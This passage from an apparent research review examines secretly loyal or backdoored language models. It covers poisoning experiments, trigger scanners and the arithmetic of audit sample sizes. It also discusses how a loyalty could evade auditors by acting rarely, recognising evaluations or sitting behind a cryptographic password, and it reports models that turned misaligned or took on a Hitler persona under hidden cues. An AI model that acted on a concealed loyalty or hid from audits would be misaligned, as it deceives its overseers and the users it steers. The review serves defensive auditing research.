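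For the learnable rule, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one particular position was at least 512. For the hard rule, all sixteen weights were random. Recovering such weights is a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible at large sizes. Kaneko uses only sixteen numbers, and so relies on a different difficulty. The possible rules look almost unrelated to one another, so adjusting a model gradually gives hardly any signal about which adjustments to make next.

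The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence, using data that was 90% ordinary instructions. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger. Accuracy below is the average of the success rates on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.50. It is measured on new lists unless stated otherwise, and all figures are for 10,000 poisoned triggers.

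| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, on its training lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The attacker and defender both improved on the learnable rule as the data grew. With Qwen, increasing the number of triggers from ten to a thousand raised the attacker's score from 0.51 to 0.79 and the defender's from 0.48 to 0.76. Neither improved on the hard rule with any amount of data. Llama's backdoor fired on 30% of new triggers, but also on 30% of new non-triggers. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training lists but had not learned the rule.

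The close match on the learnable rule was to be expected, since both sides trained the same base model on the same amount of similar data. But it does show that the result holds for a defender who trains a yes-or-no classifier, while the proof covers only a defender who repeats the attacker's procedure exactly. The failure on the hard rule is more informative. Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the learnable one. Fine-tuning didn't pick up any structure in the hard rule that would have let the attacker install it.

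Another experiment used triggers closer to those in the backdoor literature. The backdoor fired only if a message contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko tried between 30 and 10,000 examples, roughly tripling the number at each step, and recorded how many the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%. More strings required more examples, but the typical attacker and defender always needed the same number or were one step apart.

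Kaneko also adapted three earlier attacks that hide the trigger in a sentence's structure, its style or its word statistics. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which gave no protection against a defender who already had labelled examples.

### Where labelled examples would come from

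An auditor seldom has such examples. Kaneko says the result shows only that reconstruction from representative triggers is no harder than installation, not that a defender can obtain those triggers. White-box access doesn't supply them by itself, and an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko suggests that defenders might get them by deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour or by investigating after an incident. For a political backdoor, that incident may be an election the backdoor has already influenced.

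A defender may also have too few examples. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models on 60,237 conversations, including cases in which the model should refuse. If the lemma applied to those models, it would guarantee success to a defender with that many labelled conversations. An opposition party might have only a dozen suspicious screenshots, although it might succeed with far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

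In the experiment with sets of strings, Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find triggers in the backdoored model. An existing tool called Piccolo searched for strings that made the planted sentence more likely, and the defender then labelled messages by whether the model printed that sentence. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender already knew which sentence to search for, a considerable advantage over somebody who doesn't know what Marlow's slogan is, or whether there is one.

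Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call access to prompts that activate the backdoor "unrealistic in practice", and the scanner they present in *The Trigger in the Haystack* is designed to work without them. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 continuations, and looks for recurring strings. It then tests whether any of these strings changes the model's behaviour in the way a trigger would. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

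An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger worked about half the time. But they worked mainly with fixed triggers and did not study triggers that depend on context. Memorisation may not be dependable either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they trained themselves.

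### Detection without reconstruction

The lemma applies to an auditor who holds labelled triggers and so already knows that there is a backdoor. It doesn't help an auditor who has a model and no particular reason to suspect one. Conversely, a defender may find signs of a backdoor without recovering the rule that triggers it.

Haselhorst and colleagues describe a method of this kind. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the planted part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the prompts where their activations differ most.

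One of their test models had a political backdoor that made it favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The auditor's shortlist of ten groups of prompts, out of 518, scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets about 0.02. The shortlist for a backdoor triggered by obsessive devotion to Harry Potter scored 0.74. The list points to prompts that resemble the trigger, so an auditor might notice that government employment matters without learning the exact condition. The test also somewhat favoured the auditor, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they would expect to find such groups in any large collection.

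### Whether a loyalty has fired

Kaneko doesn't apply the result to political loyalties, so this argument is an inference from the paper's definitions. The lemma requires B, the efficient check of whether the backdoor fired on a given input. In the experiments, B was an exact match with one hostile sentence, and it would be equally simple for the slogan model. A defender who knew the slogan could even skip the training and classify a message by running the suspect model on it and looking for the slogan in the output.

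No such check exists for the steering model. If it writes a slightly dull speech for Marlow's opponent, no one can tell from the speech alone whether the model held back. Comparing many speeches could show a general tendency, but not whether the model held back on that particular request. There may be no yes-or-no rule to recover, since the model's behavior depends on its own assessment of each situation, including, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the risk of being caught.

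Lamerton and Roger's models are an easier case, because open encouragement of violence is easy to recognise. Even so, Lamerton and Roger couldn't use an exact match and had another language model judge each reply. Its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and it labelled the other five as loyal when the human labeller did not. A defender who learned from such labels would tend to recover a rule that is too broad.

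In Kaneko's analysis, if a fraction η of labels are wrong at random, the bound on the number of examples the defender needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is about 1.6 if one label in ten is wrong. It is 100 if the check is right only 55% of the time, and even 55% may be optimistic for a dull speech. Systematic errors, such as mistaking ordinary enthusiasm for loyalty, are worse because more data doesn't remove them.

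A defender could instead look for a general sign that the model has switched into a different mode. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for a drop in the variety of the model's possible outputs. The drop was strong when the trigger produced a fixed sentence and weaker when it produced insecure code, which can take many forms. It would probably be weaker still for a loyalty with high action breadth.

Lamerton and Roger's training data also departs from the definition of poisoning because each loyal conversation contains full replies that show what helping the politician looks like, while each of Kaneko's labels conveys only a yes or no. A defender with the same conversations would have those replies too, so they give the attacker no obvious cryptographic advantage, but the lemma as proved doesn't cover them.

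The claim that poisoning can't install an unlearnable rule probably applies to loyalties better than the claim about reconstruction does. If fine-tuning can't teach a model to print one fixed sentence under a cryptographically hard condition, it is hard to see how it could teach the model to pursue Marlow's interests under the same condition. A loyalty installed with examples alone is therefore likely to depend on cues that another model could also learn. The defender's difficulty is knowing which conversations to use as examples.

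## Whether a loyalty must act often enough to be seen

If a loyalty shows itself in ordinary conversations, an auditor doesn't need to know which ones set it off, because a large enough sample will include some of them. Kwon's post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the main argument for expecting this. Kwon starts from what a model has to do to serve somebody, and concludes that an unlocked loyalty can't have a trigger as narrow as a key. The post reports no experiments of its own.

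### What a goal requires of a model

To slip a friendly profile onto a journalist's reading list, the steering model has to represent Marlow and what Marlow wants, recognise the list as an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action. The slogan model does none of this. In Kwon's terms it executes a reflex, whereas the steering model's "trigger" is its own judgement that the moment is right.

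This difference means defenders lose Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors in classifiers. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change to the inputs that pushes the classifier towards that answer. A backdoored answer needs an unusually small change because the trigger acts as a shortcut. A model that helps Marlow in different ways at different times may contain no such shortcut.

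One of Kwon's two alternatives is to look for signs that the model is weighing whether to act. A loyal model may have to check every input for an opportunity to act on its loyalty, including the many inputs where it then does nothing. An auditor might find evidence of this in the model's written reasoning or in the probabilities it gave to answers it didn't choose. Kwon calls such methods "somewhat aspirational".

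The word "potentially" matters because a model could learn to ignore recipes and consider Marlow's interests only when politics comes up, when a clean model would also be processing information about politicians. Kwon also concedes in a footnote that a model might write out a goal as text and then follow it. A simple learned association could then start the goal-directed reasoning without any prior deliberation.

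An auditor can also list the suspects. Almost any string or pattern could be a trigger, but only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly have a model trained to serve them. The earlier estimate from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* was about 25 principals, or up to 2,000 with every insider included. Each politician added to the list means only one more candidate to check, whereas each random bit added to a password doubles the search. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests sending the same harmful request in the name of each candidate and comparing how often the model complies. It also notes that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass this obvious test.

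An auditor with a short list of principals must still work out which situations to test. Lamerton and Roger describe a search that tries every plausible principal under every plausible activation condition, with perhaps 20 automated audits for each pair. With 25 principals and 100 conditions, that comes to 50,000 audits, and in each one another model conducts a whole conversation. They consider this search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. An auditor of the steering model could drop the list of conditions, but only because that model acts so often.

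### How many conversations an auditor needs

Suppose a model has no password and prints its slogan in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations. The chance that the slogan appears in none of n independent conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 5% at n = 30,000. In general, an auditor needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate p.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An auditor who tried 10¹² of them would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the right one, and no realistic increase in testing would make success likely.

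The steering model needs another method, because each of its acts looks like an ordinary answer. The auditor has to compare rates. Imagine a test in which the model picks the better of two speeches. In one set of trials, or *arm*, the first speech carries Marlow's name, and in the other arm the same speech carries a rival's. A clean model picks the first speech 50% of the time in both arms, while the loyal model picks it 52% of the time when it carries Marlow's name. The number of trials needed in each arm is roughly

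(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting tilts in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of this size if it exists.

| What the auditor is looking for | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Recognisable act in 1 of 100 conversations | 300, for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| Recognisable act in 1 of 10,000 conversations | 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it |
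| Tilt from 50% to 60% | About 390 per arm |
| Tilt from 50% to 52% | About 9,800 per arm |
| Tilt from 50% to 51% | About 39,200 per arm |
| A 128-bit key | 10¹² trials succeed with probability 3 in 10²⁷ |

Published audits are much smaller than this. With 20 trials per arm, an auditor could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached nearly 90%. Lamerton and Roger, who acknowledge that their samples are small, based each of their scripted results on 30 responses. If none of the 30 shows a sign of loyalty, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate on those prompts is below about 10%.

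The figures for recognisable acts also depend on the auditor recognising them. In 30,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 occurs about three times. If another model reads the transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of those without the behaviour, the auditor gets about three real cases mixed with 300 false ones.

An auditor who checks for loyalty to many principals needs even more trials. If the auditor tests a clean model for loyalty to 25 people, each time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. To bring that chance back to 5%, the auditor needs a stricter threshold and about 19,300 trials per arm, or nearly a million for the whole list. For 2,000 principals, the total is around 130 million. A large laboratory could perhaps run that many short trials, but an opposition party paying for each query probably could not.

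These tests will miss a loyalty if they measure a behavior it doesn't affect. A model might judge speeches fairly but leave Marlow's worst answer out of debate summaries. Averaging can also make a tilt harder to detect. If Marlow's name raises the rate from 50% to 70%, but only in the tenth of cases where the user is an undecided voter, the average rises to 52% and the auditor needs about 9,800 trials per arm. An auditor who knew to simulate undecided voters would need about 90.

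A tilt towards Marlow doesn't prove tampering either, since a clean model may have picked up that preference from its training text. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that if accidental loyalties are common, they will make deliberate ones easier to hide. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from several companies check one another's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Comparing models from different companies would also help to distinguish a deliberate loyalty from a slant that many models share, but it wouldn't rule out an accident at one company.

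### What a rare loyalty is still worth

An attacker can make a loyalty harder to find by making it act less often, though it then helps Marlow less. If it acts in a fraction p of conversations, the expected number of acts is p times the number of tests in an audit, or p times the number of real conversations in a campaign. The loyalty can therefore act far more often in the campaign than in the audit, because a campaign can include far more conversations than an audit has tests.

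To keep the chance of appearing in 30,000 tests down to 10%, the model can act on its loyalty in at most about 1 in 285,000 conversations. If ten million people consult it once each during the campaign, it acts for Marlow about 35 times, which is very unlikely to decide an election. Over a billion conversations it acts about 3,500 times, which might matter if those users are influential enough. A loyalty that acts often enough to be useful therefore won't necessarily show up in an audit of fixed size.

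It does keep the loyalty outside the theorems. An auditor who ran a hundred times as many tests would almost certainly encounter this behaviour, but the extra tests would be of no practical help in finding a 128-bit key. Each of the 3,500 acts also reaches a user who could save the answer and show it to a journalist, although a slightly dull speech gives them little reason to.

A loyal model could also wait for a single occasion to act. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that such a model would behave well for a long time and act only once it has enough leverage, preferably by passing the loyalty to its successors. A politically loyal model might do nothing for Marlow until an official asks it for legal advice about a disputed vote count. It would never act on the loyalty in ordinary conversations, so no number of ordinary tests would reveal it.

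The auditor would then have to simulate that occasion. The same essay argues that the misconduct would probably be specific and predictable enough for highly realistic tests to catch it. Kwon similarly argues that a loyalty meant to outlast its model can spread only through the development of the next model, for instance through training data, altered weights or the instructions that shape the successor's behaviour, and that defenders can monitor those routes. The monitoring must be trustworthy, however. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier used as a safety filter. Unlike that experimental result, the claims about waiting and spreading are predictions about models more capable than any that researchers have given loyalties.

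A loyalty that waits to act also makes it harder for the attacker to check whether the training worked. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that checking requires the loyalty to be somewhat detectable, at least to the attacker, and that defenders might find the same method.

Testing is also harder because models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes. If a loyal model recognised 99 of every 100 tests and behaved well in them, only 300 of 30,000 tests could reveal its loyalty. The loyalty would in effect activate whenever no auditor was present, which is the case in nearly every real conversation, and it would need no password. But no mathematical assumption protects this condition, and an auditor who replayed real users' conversations from a company's records would give the model much less to recognise.

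### A broad loyalty behind a narrow trigger

Kwon's exception for password-activated loyalties is harder to answer, because there may be no deliberation to find until someone enters the password. Kwon says an auditor who can't find the password may be unable to detect such a loyalty before release, though audits during deployment would help.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about signatures and black-box testers covers classifiers and numerical predictors, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose a company runs an honest chatbot and the steering model behind the same interface. A conversation goes to the steering model if it contains a valid signature, and to the honest chatbot otherwise. An auditor without the signing key who gets the steering model to answer a new message has forged a signature. This is true whatever the steering model does, so the signature check hides a model with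 complete freedom of action as well as it hides one that only repeats a slogan.

The guarantee holds only when the auditor has black-box access and the attacker controls what runs behind the interface. An attacker who could only supply training examples probably couldn't install the signature check, as Kaneko's experiments with the hard rule suggest.

Fine-tuning can give a model a password, but one that is less secure than a cryptographic key. Ten words picked at random from a list of 7,776 are about as hard to guess as a 128-bit key, provided that the model responds only to all ten in order. Lamerton and Roger trained a comparison model, similar to the slogan model, to declare its love for their politician in response to a set phrase. At one point in training it also did so on 21% of inputs that lacked the phrase, and after much more training on 1%. At a rate of 1%, an auditor would need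 only about 300 such inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the declaration. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work, which also suggests that a trained password is easier to guess. If any one of the ten words were enough, the auditor would have at most 7,776 words to try. A more careful attacker might make the password more secure, but no theorem establishes how much more.

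It is also uncertain whether anyone can train the model that the trigger would unlock. A commenter on Kwon's post cites an experiment by Owain Evans's team, which fine-tuned a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when a request asked for a reply in certain tags. According to the commenter, the training examples never named Hitler and contained only harmless-looking biographical details. A narrow cue therefore produced a whole character, which the model filled in from what it already knew. The commenter sees little difference in complexity between this and an assistant that starts working for the Chinese Communist Party after an unexpected mention of bluebells.

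Kwon replies that imitating a famous person falls far short of reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models write their own replies to suit the conversation, but they pursue only one kind of action. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that chooses what to do, or when to do it, according to context.

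### Getting the trigger to the model

A locked loyalty does nothing for Marlow until a trigger reaches the model in use. A date or a politician's name will turn up by itself in ordinary conversations and, for the same reason, in an auditor's tests. A trigger with 128 bits of randomness will never turn up by accident, so somebody has to deliver it. If the trigger is a phrase that is unknown today but common next year, an audit today would miss the loyalty and the same audit next year might catch it, which is a reason to repeat audits after release.

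Marlow's campaign can't realistically ask voters to type a password, but it might persuade a company to put the trigger in the standing instructions that come before every conversation with its chatbot. The loyalty would then be active for all the company's users and for any auditor who tested the finished chatbot. For that auditor, the chatbot would be equivalent to the steering model without a lock, so the earlier arithmetic would apply. The theorem's protection applies only when the auditor tests the model without those instructions. Kaneko points out that anyone able to read the instructions could also find the trigger there.

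The campaign could also plant triggers in documents or web pages that the model reads. These triggers affect only conversations in which the model opens those pages, and the pages stay up for an opponent to find. A company that keeps records could replay the conversation and see the model act on the loyalty.

A loyalty without a password may also need contact with its principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a principal's wishes change, so the model needs a way to learn them and to recognise who is giving them. The model might rely on a password, on facts that only the principal knows, or on the principal's writing style. The essay proposes that auditors exploit this by posing as the principal, though it reports no test of the idea. Imitation could work against a model that relies on style or personal knowledge, but it would fail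 against one that requires a valid signature.

The more conversations a loyalty has to reach, the harder its trigger is to deliver. To move an election through small nudges, an attacker would have to get the trigger into an enormous number of conversations, leaving a record in many of them. An attacker who wants one official to receive bad advice on one night has to deliver it only once. The black-box theorem is therefore a much greater obstacle to finding a loyalty aimed at a few important people than to finding one aimed at the electorate.

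## Experiments on whether narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

An auditor might detect a loyalty that the model never acts on during the audit if training it in also changed the model's other answers. Researchers have studied such side effects since early 2025. They trained models to adopt bad habits and odd characters, but never loyalty to a principal, so their results apply to political loyalties only by analogy.

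### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent misalignment*, a 2025 preprint that led to an article in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The trained model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call a model *misaligned* when its behaviour departs from what its developers intended, usually by being harmful or deceptive. They call this effect *emergent misalignment* because the training examples contained only code.

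*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more revealing because the model learned to write exactly the same text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) calculated how training on each version would adjust the weights of a smaller model, and found that the adjustments were often unrelated or even opposed. This suggests that training on an answer also teaches the model something about the kind of assistant that would give it.

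Researchers usually test for the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another language model grade the answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after the insecure-code training. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose those eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

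Betley and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a trigger. This model became misaligned on unrelated questions, but only when they included the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for risky financial advice. A model trained on the advice alone misbehaved on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the trigger. In both cases the misbehaviour still extended to other subjects, but an auditor without the trigger would not have seen it.

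### How reliably the lesson spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, using 240 unfinished sentences as a broader test. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Given an unfinished sentence about being betrayed, one of the affected models described an armed confrontation, while its copy trained on secure code described ending the friendship.

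The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided any significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. A model may therefore show no broad misbehaviour only because its training was short.

Other datasets produce the effect more readily. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. But the results are sensitive to details that have little to do with harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that most of this apparent correction depended on differences in the length of the answers.

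In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on harmful training examples and on 822 test prompts before training the models on those examples. The further a prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

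If the same holds for loyalties, training a model on conversations about Marlow would change its answers about politics far more than its answers about cooking. An auditor should then look for side effects in topics close to the suspected subject. These side effects may be hard to identify, because clean models also differ from one another on politics for reasons unrelated to loyalty training.

### Why the broad lesson comes first

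A model trained on bad medical answers could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why training tends to produce general harmfulness in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They found that the two lessons have distinct *linear representations*. If a model's activations at any point are treated as a position in a space with many dimensions, a linear representation is a direction in that space that corresponds to a particular property of the output. Pushing the activations along the direction for harmfulness makes harmful answers more likely.

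Training reached the broad lesson by default. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the broad lesson requires smaller changes to the weights and is also more stable. To obtain the narrow one, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In general form, training then minimises

error on the examples + λ · D(new model, original model),

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the next piece of text differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that becomes harmful everywhere pays a higher price than one that changes only its medical answers. The containment was fragile, however. A little further training without the penalty was enough for the misbehaviour to spread again.

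Experiments by Kaczér and colleagues show that the spread of a narrowly trained behaviour can be limited without weakening the behaviour itself. After training on bad medical advice, a model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers to 51.7% of medical questions and 19.8% of general ones. With a drift penalty, those rates fell to 35.8% and 1.6%. When the researchers instead mixed in a small amount of carefully selected ordinary data, the medical rate stayed at 52.4% while the general rate fell to 1.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar for bad legal and security advice. The researchers wanted to protect companies that let customers fine-tune their models. For an auditor, this means that a model can fully retain a planted habit while showing almost no sign of it in answers to unrelated questions.

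Models may not have a single broad representation of misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model family, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

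### Misbehaviour that disappears from standard tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful examples with ordinary ones, training on ordinary examples afterwards, and rewording the training requests so that the bad answers seem acceptable. All three mostly worked on the eight standard questions, but the misbehaviour came back when the questions resembled the harmful training data. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

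In one experiment, the training recipes for fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned the sea. It gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, also gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions.

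Another experiment mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a line of Python code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost entirely safe without the cue, but about a quarter of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present.

| Training | Model | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
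|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Answer in Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Answer in Python format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer in Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
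| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Answer in Python format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A stated educational purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows the control that Betley and colleagues originally judged harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the educational wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was weak in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

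Training on ordinary chats afterwards was the most effective repair, but it was incomplete. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the Python cue. If 0.41% of answers were misaligned, an auditor who knew the cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Collecting more answers to the standard questions would be little help to an auditor who didn't know the cue.

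The remaining method is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it to be malicious and evil. The resulting models misbehaved under some harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking. The same instructions did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

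How the developer produces the training answers also affects the rate of misaligned answers. In a further test, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions incorrectly when instructed to. When the instruction was repeated later, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

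These experiments are small, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar finding from a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic's training methods, gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The misalignment vanished from tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

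### Characters and conditions that the examples never name

The training examples don't have to be harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) includes the Hitler experiment that the commenter on Kwon's post cited. The training set mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary ones. Only the 90 came with the cue, a formatting instruction. When a question included that instruction, GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

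Clarke and colleagues point out that the ordinary examples confined the character to prompts containing the formatting instruction. A model trained only on the 90 answers adopted the character with or without that instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress this character with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to formatted questions. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs, but in those nine, repeating the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the character back in many cases. A trained activation condition can therefore include inputs its maker never intended and probably would not have guessed. But the results varied greatly between runs, and a differently worded inoculation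 prompt left a much narrower set of cues that brought the character back.

In an *inductive backdoor*, the model itself infers the activation condition. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a film robot, has in the second film of its series. When told that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film. It had inferred both the condition and the behaviour from what it had previously learned about the films.

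This kind of backdoor also lies outside Kaneko's lemma, because the training data contained no inputs like the one that triggered it. A defender with the same examples could reproduce the flaw by repeating the training, but would find no reason in the examples to ask about that year. A political equivalent, which nobody has shown to be possible, might be a model that learns an adviser's habits from harmless office correspondence and starts behaving like a party loyalist when it encounters an election date.

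### Clean examples can sharpen a trigger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data to poisoned data strengthens a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name, the copy answered 72% of general questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and still used only English for everyone else.

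More training doesn't explain the change, because repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name always occurs together with the number task, and training tends to associate the German with the task. Once the model has also seen the task without Michael and without German, only the name can account for the difference. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that passes to the new model is

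L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The number q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then L ≈ 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the agreement with the measured 72% is not independent evidence.

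The effect also appeared with behaviour unlike the German numbers. Training on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book made models answer like someone from the nineteenth century. A model trained with 600 such examples linked to Michael did this in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the untrained model.

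The clean examples generally had to resemble the poisoned ones for the effect to appear. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated it. As an exception to the main result, one of the two language models learned the German backdoor without clean data when it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples. All the language experiments used small models.

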